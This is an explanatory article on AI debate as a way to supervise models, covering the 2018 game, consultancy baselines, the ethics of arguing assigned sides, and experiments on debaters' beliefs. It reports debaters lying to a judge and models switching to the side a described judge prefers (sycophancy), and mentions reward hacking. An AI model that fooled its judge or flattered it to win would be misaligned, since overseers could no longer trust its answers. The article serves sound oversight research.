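# AI debate: whether debaters argue in good faith or to win

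## How a judged debate between AI systems works

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions that the supervisor cannot settle alone. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue over an answer in front of a judge, and the judge decides which is right. The judge may be a person or a less capable AI model. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018) while working at OpenAI. Since then, researchers have run debates between people and between language models (the kind of system behind chatbots), and some have begun to train models on the verdicts.

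### Grading work that the grader cannot check

Chat assistants learn much of their behaviour from grades. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or rank a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those scores, and training then pushes the first model towards outputs with high predicted scores. The graders need not be able to do the task themselves. For example, Irving and his co-authors note that a person may have no idea how to steer a robot's joints through a backflip but can still see whether the backflip was any good. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) explicitly assume that, for many tasks, it is easier to evaluate an outcome than to produce the right behaviour.

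The trouble starts when evaluating outputs is too hard as well. A grader may have to judge a summary of a document too long to read, the log of a programming agent's work over thousands of steps, or a research report in an unfamiliar field. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that if graders cannot tell true outputs from false ones, RLHF will train models merely to sound truthful. The search for methods that still work in this situation is called scalable oversight. Some researchers describe the problem as supervising AI systems more intelligent than humans, as in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), but it also arises when graders only lack knowledge or reading time.

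One way to check an AI system's answer is to have another system point out flaws in it, so that the human only has to assess the flaw. But the alleged flaw may be as hard to assess as the answer, or it may not be a flaw at all, and then somebody has to point out the flaw in the criticism, and so on. In a debate, this exchange continues until the remaining disagreement is small enough for the judge to settle. OpenAI's 2018 post *AI safety via debate*, which accompanied the paper, compares the debaters to expert witnesses arguing in front of a jury.

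### The 2018 game

In its simplest form the game has five parts:

1. Both debaters see the question.
2. Each debater states an answer, and the two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner.
5. The reward is zero-sum, meaning that what one debater gains the other loses, and each debater tries to maximise its probability of winning.

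The judge picks the winner by following an instruction in ordinary language, such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." This instruction is the only part of the game that refers to truth. The reward doesn't depend directly on whether an answer is correct, because in the intended use nobody has an answer key.

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice, one of the debaters, proposes Alaska. The judge can't easily grade that answer alone without knowing whether there is a better destination. Bob proposes Bali, which is warmer, and the judge now leans towards Bob. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The judge hadn't thought of this and switches back to Alaska, until Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate stops when one side has nothing left to say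 that it expects to change the judge's mind, rather than when the judge feels sure. In this example, the judge could have felt sure after Bob proposed Bali and again after Alice objected, and would have been missing something both times.

The debaters follow one line of argument down to its most contested point, rather than listing everything relevant to the choice, such as the quality of the beaches or the Alaskan summer. If Alice abandons Alaska halfway and says "Hawaii" instead, she should lose, because she has conceded that Bali beat her first answer. This rule would be strange between people, since changing your mind in response to a good argument is normally a virtue. It makes sense in the game because the analysis focuses on the end of training, when both debaters are supposed to open with the best answer they have.

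"AI safety via debate" compares a judged debate to the board game Go. A novice cannot tell whether a champion's opening move was good, because that depends on an enormous tree of possible continuations. But the novice can watch two equally strong players finish the game and count the score. A single game between strong players is evidence about the whole tree, and the hope is that a single line of argument between strong debaters can be evidence about all the arguments that nobody had time to make.

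Debate is mainly a way to train the model. One model plays both sides (self-play), which keeps the debaters evenly matched, and the verdicts supply the reward. Once training is done, the user can stop after step 2 and take the answer. Human judges are too slow and expensive to read every debate, so Irving and his co-authors suggest training another model to predict the human verdict.

### The first experiment: handwritten digits

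Language models in 2018 were not good enough to hold such an argument, so "AI Safety via Debate" reports a test on images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Both debaters see the whole image, and the judge sees only the pixels they reveal. Each debater declares which digit it is arguing for, and then they take turns revealing one pixel at a time until the judge has six pixels (four in a harder version). They can reveal only non-black pixels that are really in the image, so they can select evidence but can't invent it.

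The judge was an image classifier trained beforehand to recognise digits from a handful of random non-black pixels and then left unchanged. The debater whose declared digit the classifier rated as more likely won. One debater always had to argue for the true digit and the other for a false one.

| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest debater's win rate, liar not bound to one digit | Honest debater's win rate, both digits declared in advance |
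|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

To keep the big jump in the last column from simply reflecting the cut from ten possible digits to two, the researchers played out all nine possible lies for every image and counted the image as a win for the liar if any one of them succeeded. Making the liar declare a digit and stick to it did make a large difference. When the liar could change its answer, and any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for lying, honesty lost most of its advantage in the four-pixel game.

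Most of the successful lies were claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9, and a 5 was particularly easy to pass off as an 8. The paper attributes this to the rule against revealing black pixels, because the quickest way to refute an 8 is to show a black spot where the 8 would have ink.

This is a toy case, and OpenAI called the experiments "quite preliminary". The debaters were not trained. Instead, a search program chose each move by exploring 10,000 continuations with full access to the judge, so the results describe near-perfect players and are weak evidence about trained models. The judge's handicap was also artificial. Handwritten digits are easy to read, and the classifier struggled only because it saw very little of each image, whereas the long-term worry is about judges who can see everything and still not understand it. The researchers also decided in advance which debater would lie.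 They argue that if honesty wins against every liar, a debater trained to play optimally would become honest, but they did not train one to test this.

The most important gap is that a revealed pixel is always true, while a sentence can be false. An informal experiment with people in all three roles did allow false statements. Two debaters looked at a photograph of a cat or a dog and could tell the judge anything, but each could reveal only one pixel, which was guaranteed to be accurate. In the paper's example, Alice truthfully says that a certain spot is the cat's green eye. Bob, who has to argue for a dog, says it is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also show green above or below that spot, and Bob has to keep inventing explanations until they disagree about a single pixel, which Alice reveals. The honest player usually won, but a formal test was left to later work.

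### What can vary

Later researchers kept the basic shape of the game and changed nearly everything else. The main choices are these:

- Researchers can assign each debater a side to defend, or they can hold an open debate, in which at least one debater picks its own side.
- Debaters can write each round simultaneously, without seeing what the opponent is writing, or sequentially, which lets the second speaker answer the first within the same round.
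- Debaters can hold evidence that the judge never sees in full, such as a story from which they may only quote, or everyone can work from the same material.
- The usual set-up has two debaters and one judge, but Irving and his co-authors also sketched versions with a new pair of debaters at every step and with several judges voting.
- The verdict can serve as a reward for training the debaters, or it can simply inform whoever has to make a decision.

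Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, compared many of these options across nine sets of questions, using about five million calls to language models. They found no significant difference between simultaneous and sequential turns, or between one round and three. However, the models had not been trained to debate, and a trained debater might make better use of an extra round.

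Models have since been trained on debates, and one run at Google DeepMind used a setup very different from the holiday example. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) had one model play two roles on mathematics problems. As Alice, it writes a solution. As Bob, it critiques Alice's solution without offering a rival answer. A weaker model, which is not itself trained, reads the solution and the critique and votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct. If six of the eight votes go to Alice, she receives a reward of 0.75 and Bob receives 0.25. The researchers chose mathematics because they could check the answers afterwards and see when the judge had been fooled, but they kept the correct answers out of the debate training.

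### Consultancy, the usual comparison

To test whether having an opponent helps, researchers need to compare debate with a format that has none. Most later experiments have used the one Michael and colleagues introduced, called consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge asks questions and then decides. In their experiment, the debaters and consultants were mostly students from New York University's debate team, who had read a long science-fiction story that the judge had not. The consultant had a 50% chance of having to argue for the wrong answer. Consultants could write twice as much per turn as debaters, so that judges got the same amount of text per round in both formats. Judges were right in 84% of the debates and 74% of the consultancies.

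Consultancy was designed as a worst case of RLHF. In both, a non-expert has to grade an expert who may be unreliable, and nobody is there to object. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in effect judging a consultancy.

Comparing debate with consultancy favors debate when the consultant has to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Real assistants make mistakes, but not on half of all questions, and not because they were told to. For this reason, Kenton and colleagues (2024) said consultancy was probably a weak baseline, and they also tested open consultancy, in which the consultant argues for the answer it would have given itself. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, dropped assigned positions altogether. Their consultant defends its own solution, and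 in the debate version a critic reads that solution and may agree with it. A simpler baseline is to let the judge answer without help, and a debate format can beat consultancy comfortably without beating this baseline.

### Group discussion and public debate

Much of the research with "debate" in its title is not about judged debate. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) had several copies of a model answer the same question, read each other's answers and revise their own over a few rounds. In one example, which involves counting the gems in a treasure chest, one copy answers 225 and another gives the correct answer, 595. After reading the other solution, the mistaken copy changes its answer to 560, and a round later to 595. The aim is agreement, with no judge and no reward for winning, so this is better described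 as group discussion. Unlike a debater in the 2018 game, a model in this setup can concede without losing.

Public debates among people work differently. In June 2023, the Canadian series Munk Debates held its *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023), in which two speakers on each side argued over the motion that "AI research and development poses an existential threat". The audience voted before and after, but there was no answer key to compare the vote with, and the result would not be used to train the speakers. Competitive debaters also lose credit for every opposing argument they leave unanswered, whereas a debater in the AI game only has to find a flaw in one, which allows a short exchange to replace a long one.

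The biggest difference is that the 2018 design does not require listeners to assume that debaters believe what they argue. Someone who watches a scientist argue on a stage that AI is dangerous will normally assume that the scientist thinks so, and many people assume the same when two chatbots argue. Under the 2018 design, debaters are expected to try to win, and its designers hope that honesty follows because, in front of a competent judge, lying is harder than refuting a lie.

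After the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, someone asked Julian Michael, first author on the consultancy experiments, whether rewarding good debaters also rewards manipulation. He called this a common worry and said that one has to rely on the other debater to expose the lie. He added that judges could refuse to accept arguments from anyone who is not clearly working in good faith. This second safeguard requires good faith from the debaters, which the original game never did. That raises the question of whether a debate can find the truth if the debaters do not say what they believe.

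## What it means to argue in good faith

If judges are to turn away debaters who are not working in good faith, as Julian Michael suggested, they need some way to tell who those debaters are. That is harder than it sounds, because "good faith" can mean at least four different things:

1. The speaker believes the position.
2. The speaker believes each claim offered in support of it.
3. The speaker discloses any evidence they know of that counts against it.
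4. The speaker will concede if the other side turns out to have the better argument.

A criminal defence lawyer meets some of the demands of good faith but not others. She may privately think her client is guilty without her closing speech being considered a fraud, but she may not offer evidence she knows is false. American rules of professional conduct require her to tell the court about a binding precedent against her client if the prosecution has missed it, but she keeps quiet about the damaging things her client told her. She also can't give up the case because the prosecutor made a good point. *The Duties Of Advocacy* (2006) describes advocates in general as unable to change their position easily, unlike partners in a dialogue.

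A competitive debater with an assigned side is in much the same situation as the lawyer, but has no duty to report precedents. A scientist defending a pet theory, by contrast, can believe the theory and every measurement he cites, and publish the anomalies, yet never concede. He is more sincere than the lawyer, but his colleagues can learn very little about the latest results from his continued support, since he would have supported the theory whatever the results were.

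The 2018 debate game requires none of the four standards, and it penalises conceding. A reasonable working definition of good faith, somewhere in the middle of the list, is that a speaker gives their real reasons and doesn't hide counter-evidence they know about. Someone can meet that standard while being unsure of the conclusion, provided they say so.

### Lying and sincere assertion

Arguing for something you don't believe resembles lying, but whether it is lying depends on what a lie requires besides disbelief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), the most widely accepted definition of lying is telling another person something you believe is false, intending them to believe it.

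On the usual definition of lying, the statement itself may be true. In a short story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner tries to mislead his interrogators by telling them that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He thinks the man is somewhere else, but the comrade really is there, and the guards catch him. The prisoner lied on the usual definition, but some philosophers disagree because they also require the claim to be false.

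Most debate experiments have used a cruder standard, in which the "liar" is whichever debater has to defend the answer marked wrong in the answer key. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, object that a debater isn't lying if it believes the wrong answer it defends. Such a debater could also argue as effectively as its opponent, which undermines the hope that lies are harder to defend than to refute. They therefore measured their models' beliefs before any debate began.

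Many philosophers add another condition, which matters more here: a lie has to be an assertion. An actor who says "I am the Prince of Denmark" makes a statement he believes to be false, but he doesn't assert it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes several attempts to say what the difference is:

- Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan hold that a speaker asserts something only if they think the circumstances justify the listener in believing that they mean it.
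- Thomas Carson holds that a liar must warrant the truth of the statement, meaning that they promise or guarantee it, at least implicitly. He imagines two hardened negotiators who each know that the other routinely misstates his limits. When one says "that is the highest I can go", he guarantees nothing, so he doesn't lie.
- Hugo Grotius, writing in the seventeenth century, thought that nobody can lie to a person who has expressly consented to hear untruths.

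On any of these accounts, a debater does not lie by defending an assigned position if the judge knows it was assigned. The debater says "The answer is B" as part of a role rather than as a sincere assertion (a first-person claim that something is true).

Not everyone accepts this kind of excuse. Roy Sorensen defines lying as asserting what one does not believe, and he counts a statement as an assertion if someone who had only that statement to go on might believe it. By that test, a speaker can lie to listeners who all know the statement is false. Carson complained that Chisholm and Feehan's definition has a "very odd and unacceptable result", namely that a notorious liar cannot lie to people he knows distrust him. The encyclopedia entry points out that Carson's own definition seems to have the same result.

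Speaking without inviting trust is unusual in most settings but normal in AI debate. When Bob calls the cat's green eye a blade of grass in the 2018 photograph game, the judge knows that he may be playing the liar. Because Bob hasn't invited trust, several definitions of lying would not count his claim as a lie. The judge may still be misled by the claim, even if it doesn't count as a lie.

When the judge is a model, it is unclear whether a debater can lie to it. Under the traditional definition, one can lie only to someone one takes to be a person, which excludes robots. Other philosophers think lying to a robot is possible. Which view is right doesn't seem to affect how reliable the verdict is.

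### Where the excuse runs out

A speaker's role excuses one-sided argument only while the audience knows about the role. A student's speech for an assigned side is harmless in the debating hall, but someone who later sees a two-minute clip can't tell that the side was assigned. Readers have the same problem when a user asks a chatbot for a one-sided essay and then posts it under a neutral headline.

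An audience that agrees to hear both sides may discount a debater's enthusiasm for the conclusion, but it will usually still assume that the quotations are real. Its agreement therefore doesn't excuse fabricated or misrepresented evidence. When Robert Newman and Keith Sanders checked 71 pieces of evidence from a final at West Point, then the home of the American national tournament, they found three fabrications and 23 misrepresentations.

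Courts deal with the problem by imposing rules on advocates. *Commentator's Response to J. Goodwin 'Norms of Advocacy'* (Cameron, 2013) notes that such rules limit how much the judge has to discount what advocates say. The early AI debate experiments had a similar constraint built in, which guaranteed that each revealed pixel was accurate.

Developers of AI systems have had to draw the same line for their chatbots, which users often ask to write speeches and play characters. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 sets high standards of honesty but applies them only to sincere assertions. Under it, arguing a side, persuasive writing and role-play that the user has set up do not count as lying. The February 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's rulebook for its models, requires the assistant by default not to mislead users, including by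 deliberately withholding information that would materially change their understanding. A user can override this default with an explicit instruction.

Both companies thus let a model argue for something it would not assert in its own voice. These exemptions make the most sense when the person giving the instruction is also the audience. But in a judged debate, a researcher assigns the side and a judge reads the arguments, so somebody has to make sure the judge knows the rules.

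### The dispute over debating both sides

American college debaters disagreed for years about what it means to argue in good faith. In switch-side debating, each team argues for the motion in half of the preliminary rounds and against it in the other half. Greene and Hicks, in *Debating Conviction*, date the controversy over this practice from 1954 to 1966 and trace its beginning to the national motion for 1954–55, which was that the United States should extend diplomatic recognition to the communist government of China. The topic was awkward because Senator Joseph McCarthy's hunt for communists was still under way.

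The military academies at West Point and Annapolis refused to debate the motion because they worried about cadets in uniform opposing American foreign policy. A group of teachers' colleges and some schools in Virginia also refused. Some critics feared that students who spoke for recognition would become more open to communist propaganda. At least one director of debate avoided the affirmative side because he feared that people would take his students for communist sympathisers and perhaps investigate them. An investigator who heard about a debate afterwards might not care why a student had praised recognition, even though the judge in the room would have known the reason.

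In his 1957 article "The Ethics of Debating Both Sides", Richard Murphy made the ethical case against the practice. He regarded debate as a form of public speaking and held that a "public statement is a public commitment". In his view, a student who advocates a policy without believing in it breaks that commitment, and tournaments required students to do so in order to take part.

Nicholas Cripe replied the same year with the article "Debating Both Sides in Tournaments Is Ethical". Defenders of the practice rejected Murphy's starting point and saw a tournament as more like a laboratory, where students could safely try out arguments and beliefs. The two camps also disagreed about whether a student should arrive with a conviction and defend it, or debate first and form a conviction afterwards.

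In 1966 Dennis Day went further, arguing that democracies had more to fear from true believers than from people who argued without conviction. He thought the best remedy was to make students argue against their own beliefs. They would learn to state other people's convictions well and become committed to settling questions through free and full debate, whatever the outcome. Day therefore also wanted sincerity, but in students' commitment to debate rather than in the positions they argued.

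Greene and Hicks are suspicious of this transfer. They compare it to how professional experts establish authority by displaying detachment, and they think it ties debate to a particular liberal view of democracy. They don't conclude that debaters should argue only for what they believe. Their critics view arguing both sides more favorably, saying that it breaks down us-versus-them thinking and that the decision to keep the China topic may even have helped to restrain McCarthyism.

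More recent objections are about whom the detachment hurts. Lawrence Grandpre, one of the critics Greene and Hicks discuss, argues that tournament debate turns black suffering into a reason for or against a policy, used to win a round. White students can even use black radical writers against black opponents. Some teams have asked whether a topic on slavery would oblige them to argue that slavery was good. *The Project and Switch Side Debate* answers that switching sides involves more than defending both halves of a good-or-bad question, since an issue can have more than two sides. That is a fair point, but it works only if the motion leaves room for a side that the students can bear to defend.

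Murphy was concerned with the speaker's integrity and Day with the student's education, but neither concern settles whether the better side wins. In 1956, Harvard's student newspaper, the Crimson, remarked that the forces of good often lose in college debate because the opposition is better prepared, more fluent, or lucky enough to have the last word. This is a much more serious complaint than hypocrisy for someone who wants to use AI debate to check answers.

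### What a hired argument is worth

Even if the ethics are settled and everybody knows the roles, a listener still has to decide how much to learn from someone who would have argued for the same conclusion regardless. The best-known answer among people who work on AI risk comes from *The Bottom Line* (2007), an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and the dangers of AI. The essay has shaped how many people in that field talk about motivated argument.

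He imagines an auction of two sealed boxes, A and B, one of which contains a diamond. Certain signs, such as a blue stamp, make a box somewhat more likely to hold the diamond. A clever arguer sells his services to the highest bidder, the owner of box B. The arguer first writes "And therefore, box B contains the diamond!" at the bottom of a sheet of paper. Then he fills the space above with every sign that favours B and leaves out every sign that favours A.

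Once the hired arguer has written his bottom line, nothing he adds above it can change how well it correlates with the contents of the box. The line is evidence about which owner paid more. A curious inquirer first lists the signs on both boxes and weighs them, then writes down "85%". She would have written a different number if the signs had been different, so her bottom line is evidence about the diamond.

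This is true of the bottom line but not of the whole sheet of paper. The arguer wrote the upper lines after looking at the boxes, and what he could write there depended on what he found. If it is easier to build a strong case for a true conclusion than for a false one, the strength of his case is evidence of whether his conclusion is true.

Suppose, for example, that the listener starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that box B holds the diamond. The arguer can make a strong case for B 90% of the time when B holds the diamond, and 60% of the time when it doesn't.

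| What the arguer comes up with | If B has the diamond | If A has the diamond | Listener's new probability for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A strong case | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| Only a weak case | 10% | 40% | 20% |

The listener learns little from a strong case, because they expected a hired arguer to come up with something, but they learn a lot from a weak one. If a well-paid professional has had all week to examine box B and can report only that it is slightly lighter than box A, the listener should bid on box A.

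Silence about a particular sign can be informative for the same reason. Shininess counts against a box, so someone arguing for B would want to mention it if A were shiny. If he talks about stamps and weights but never mentions shininess, A probably isn't shiny, and B might be.

Goodwin (2013), in *Norms of advocacy*, argues that advocates such as lawyers and public relations professionals take on an obligation to make the best case they can, and that in doing so they show their audience the limits of what is arguable. A half-hearted advocate is less useful for showing those limits than a zealous one, because a weak case might only mean that he didn't try.

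The listener can learn from the arguer's case only if the arguer has made a real effort, has found or been able to find something the listener hasn't already taken into account, and can't make signs up. A listener who has inspected both boxes just as carefully, and knows what all the signs mean, learns nothing from the arguer's list. If the arguer can paint a blue stamp on any box, he will have a strong case whichever box holds the diamond, and both rows of the table become worthless. So when an advocate is assigned a side, whether he believes the position matters far less to the listener than whether his supporting claims are right.

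Yudkowsky meant the essay as a caution about one's own thinking, not as a way to dismiss opponents. He warned that "my opponent is a clever arguer" is itself a clever argument for anyone who wants to keep their existing beliefs. A clever arguer can still be right. In his example, the world's cleverest arguer may point out that the Sun is shining, and it is still probably daytime.

### Assuming bad faith

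In *Assume Bad Faith*, Zack Davis (2023), who writes for the rationality and AI forum LessWrong, asks what happens if listeners stop expecting sincerity from anyone. He defines bad faith as a mismatch between someone's apparent reasons and their real ones, which is different from meaning harm. A soldier who waves a white flag and then opens fire acts in bad faith, but a soldier who shoots at you while in uniform does not, because his uniform makes his purpose clear. By this definition, a debater who openly defends an assigned side is acting in good faith, even without believing the position.

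Davis thinks hidden motives are everywhere in ordinary disagreements. When two people only want the right answer, they tend to converge quickly. If I think the concert is on Thursday and you have just seen on the website that it's on Friday, I change my mind. Some disagreements last for years instead, and he infers that the people in them usually have some other motive. He gives the example of a factory owner and an environmentalist who argue before a regulator about whether a certain gas makes birds sad. Their real disagreement is about whether the factory should expand onto the wetlands, and they argue about birds only because the regulator has the power to protect them.

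He also argues that a listener usually doesn't need to work out whether a speaker is lying or merely biased. If someone calls a green apple red, the report is equally useless whether they are lying or wearing rose-coloured glasses. He grants that a biased person will often give way to a good enough counterargument, while a liar keeps going and invents more lies to cover the first. But an AI debater that gains nothing by giving way may behave like the liar whatever it believes, so its manner may not show whether it is honest.

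Readers of the essay raised some good objections. One pointed out that people can start from different assumptions, so a lasting disagreement doesn't prove a hidden motive. Another objected that Davis never establishes what other people mean by "bad faith". If they mean deliberate misrepresentation, as many do, showing that unconscious motives are common doesn't show that bad faith is common. A third thought he had missed the purpose of the advice to assume good faith, which is to stop quarrels from escalating. People can follow that advice without believing anything false about the other person.

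Davis's practical recommendation withstands most of these objections. He says that people should, by default, assess arguments on their merits and treat the speaker's intentions as off-topic. Questioning motives is harder to do well, and he would keep it for opponents who stonewall. This default is possible because, as Dalla Rosa and Mancini (2024) argue in *Sincere and Insincere Arguing*, an argument can be evaluated for its content and structure whoever put it forward, even though arguing is a social activity that cannot be separated from the people doing it.

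The judge's task in the 2018 game is roughly to stick to the object level. This doesn't require guessing whether the debaters are sincere, but it does require telling a good argument from a bad one. In the factory dispute, the regulator can ignore everyone's motives if she can read the studies on birds. If she can't, she has to rely on each side to catch the other's mistakes or go back to asking whom she can trust.

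## Assigned and chosen sides, and what debaters believe

In the 2018 game, the debaters chose their own answers, and both could choose the same one. In most experiments since then, researchers have assigned the sides, usually one right answer and one wrong answer per question. How the sides are set matters even if the judge ignores the debaters' motives, because it affects which arguments the judge hears and how convincing the bad ones are.

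### Three ways to hand out sides

Suppose that a question has two possible answers, A and B, and that the model thinks A is right.

Researchers can assign both sides, so that one copy of the model argues for A and another for B. Every answer then gets a defence, and experiments are easy to compare because a judge who learns nothing from the debate will be right half the time. But one debater has to defend an answer it would have rejected, and it may do this badly. Kenton and colleagues point out that the models in their experiments had been trained to be honest, which may hamper a debater with a false answer to defend. If so, the debater with the true answer wins partly because its opponent is bad at arguing for a false one, and a model without that training could be harder to beat.

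Alternatively, one debater picks its answer and the other has to oppose it. This is closer to how people would use debate in practice. They would ask the model a question, and if it answered A, a second copy would argue against A. The second copy would have objected just as readily if the first had answered B, so the judge can learn only from how good the objection is, not from the fact that there is one.

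Elasky and colleagues removed this last obligation by letting the critic agree with the proposer's answer. The critic's choice to agree or disagree is therefore evidence about the answer, even before the judge reads any arguments. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the proposer is right 80% of the time, and the critic disputes 70% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. A disputed answer is then wrong 64% of the time, and an undisputed answer is right 92% of the time.

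The drawback is that no one is guaranteed to argue against A. If the proposer and the critic are copies of one model, they may well share the same mistake and agree, leaving the judge with no objection to consider. The calculation also assumes that the critic gains nothing by disputing right answers or accepting wrong ones, which depends on how the critic is rewarded.

### Should an adviser have to defend falsehoods?

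The same problem is worse in consultancy, because nobody contradicts a consultant who has to defend a wrong answer, and every judge the consultant misleads counts against the method. Fabien Roger (2024) argued in *Open consultancy* that this makes consultancy look worse than it needs to. Someone who just wanted an answer would let the consultant choose which side to defend.

In Roger's version, the adviser picks an answer and justifies it. A non-expert then says how likely the answer is to be correct, and that probability is the adviser's reward. The non-expert is needed only during training, and afterwards the user takes whichever answer the adviser picks.

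Roger argues that the reward will lead even a possibly deceptive model to choose the true answer to argue for, provided that true answers are easier to argue for. Write $c_c$ for how convincing the adviser can make the correct answer and $c_i$ for how convincing it can make the incorrect one. An adviser who knows both numbers and wants the reward picks the answer with the larger number, so it picks the correct answer exactly when $c_c > c_i$. Ordinary consultancy can beat a coin toss only under the same condition. The argument doesn't depend on which answer the adviser believes, but on the hope that the true answer is also the easier one to argue for.

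The exception is when the judge can't tell good justifications from bad ones, or prefers the bad ones. If $c_c = c_i$, a deceptive adviser can pick the wrong answer every time without any disadvantage to itself, while an adviser with random sides would be on the right side half the time. Roger replies that if you knew you were in this situation, you should toss a coin instead of consulting an AI.

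He also claimed that open consultancy can beat debate when judges are erratic. In his toy model, the convincingness of the correct answer is normally distributed around $\epsilon$, that of the incorrect answer is distributed around $-\epsilon$, and both have a standard deviation $\sigma$ that is much larger than $\epsilon$. In a debate, the correct side wins only if its case happens to come across better on that occasion, which has a probability of

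$$P(c_c > c_i) = \Phi\left(\sqrt{2}\,\epsilon/\sigma\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. If $\epsilon$ is a tenth of $\sigma$, this is about 56%. The adviser can't predict the noise, so its best policy is to pick the correct answer every time, and a user who takes its word for it is right 100% of the time.

Another of Roger's examples is a mathematical statement that can only be settled by a long calculation with an unpredictable result. A debater with an assigned side shouldn't do this calculation in front of the judge, since half the time the result will go against the debater's side. An adviser who is free to choose a side can do the calculation first. Roger suggests that starting a calculation without knowing the result could even be a sign of good faith.

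Akbir Khan, who has run debate experiments, didn't accept the premise. He said he could write a plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational, and a judge who saw only one of them might accept either. In consultancy, $c_c$ and $c_i$ can therefore both be high. In a debate the judge has to choose between the two arguments, and Khan thinks most of the benefit comes from this comparison. Roger's toy model leaves the comparison out, because it treats the two cases as equally convincing whether the judge reads them apart or side by side. Roger agreed that debate would probably work better for very smart AI systems, but thought it was an open empirical question when this starts to matter.

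A researcher who had used the 50/50 assignment defended it on different grounds. If an adviser is right 90% of the time, a judge can score 90% by always agreeing, and the experiment wouldn't measure how well the judge supervises anyone. A 50% baseline makes it easier to see what the judge learns from each method. This is a good defence of the assignment as a way to measure supervision. But someone deciding whether to adopt debate still needs to know if it beats an adviser that picks its own answer, and a comparison with 50/50 consultancy doesn't test that.

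Kenton and colleagues partly answered this by reanalysing their debates with assigned sides. They asked the debater model each question directly and labelled the debater defending the model's answer as having "chosen" its side. The model's direct answer was right on 88% of the questions that came with a text to read, 84% of the text questions without one, and 71% of the questions with images.

Judges in open consultancy mostly accepted the adviser's wrong answers. Judges in open debate caught more of these errors but also rejected more right answers. Overall accuracy was no better than in open consultancy, and on the reading questions it was worse. This is partly because right answers are more common than wrong ones. If the model is right 84% of the time, losing one percentage point on its right answers cancels a gain of about five points on its wrong ones. For training, catching more errors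 may still be worth rejecting more right answers, because a judge who approves a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat it.

The same data count against Roger in one respect, because judges did worse when an adviser defended its own wrong answer than when the researchers had picked the wrong answer for it. Kenton and his co-authors suspect this is because models tend to make mistakes on harder questions. So the 50/50 assignment gives judges too many falsehoods, as Roger says, but those falsehoods are also easier to spot than a real adviser's would be.

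### Which side models pick in front of a judge

Kenton's relabelled debaters never actually chose anything. Carro and colleagues did ask debaters to choose, after first finding out what they thought.

The researchers started with 300 questions that have no answer key. Of these, 250 came from two collections of mostly moral scenarios, and the other 50 were contentious questions such as whether artificial general intelligence is a threat to humanity. They asked four models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash) each question five times and counted each model's most common response as its prior belief. Then they reworded the questions, asked again, and dropped any question on which at least one model changed its stance, which left 145.

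This is a modest standard for calling something a belief, and the researchers describe the method as relatively weak. The prompt forbade neutral answers, so even a model with no view had to give one. But the stances were stable enough to test whether models stick to them when they have an incentive to win.

The researchers then described a judge who would dislike the model's stance and asked the model which side it would like to defend. In their example, the model puts duty above retribution, and the judge is vindictive and drawn to vigilante justice. All four models often switched to the side the judge would prefer. Without a description of the judge, they rarely departed from their earlier stance.

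Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more often as consultants, with no opponent, while the two OpenAI models switched more often in debates.

Carro and her co-authors call this sycophancy (telling listeners what the speaker thinks they want to hear). That describes the behaviour well enough, but the prompt also included the instruction "Your goal is to convince the judge". A human debater who could choose her side might make the same choice in front of the same judge, and her teammates would call it good tactics. Either way, a chosen side is poor evidence of belief if the debater knows anything about the judge. This is also a weakness in Roger's scheme, because an adviser rewarded for convincing the judge will pick the wrong answer if the judge's prejudices make it more convincing.

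### Does arguing from belief help a debater win?

The vindictive judge was fictional, and the judge in the actual debates was always Claude 3.5 Haiku, a weaker model instructed to stay objective. Each pair of models debated every question twice with simultaneous turns and twice with sequential turns, for 1,740 debates per format. Each debater had three turns of about 200 words.

The researchers scored persuasiveness with Elo ratings, the system used for chess players, in which the gap between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other. In simultaneous debates, o3 was rated 110.7 and Gemini 2.0 Flash −88.3. That gap predicts that o3 would win about 76% of their debates, and it won 80%.

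They then split each model into two players, one arguing for what the model believed and one arguing against it. All four models had higher ratings when they argued for their own beliefs, and the consultancy results were consistent with this. In sequential debates, Claude Sonnet 4 and o3 were about equally strong when each defended its own belief. Claude was well behind o3 overall in these debates because its rating fell much more when it had to argue against its belief.

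However, when GPT-5-chat compared arguments that another model had made for and against its own belief on the same question, it rated those against the belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported with evidence. It compared the arguments in pairs without knowing which was which. Carro and her co-authors suggest that this may be because lying takes people more mental effort and often produces longer, more elaborate stories, though they doubt how far this applies to AI systems. Another possible reason is that the unpopular side of a question needs a more ingenious argument.

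The second speaker also had an advantage in sequential debates, winning significantly more often than chance in five of the six model pairings, all except o3 against Gemini. Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between sequential and simultaneous debates, but the two results are compatible, because if the right answer goes second half the time, a bias towards the second speaker can help it about as often as it hurts.

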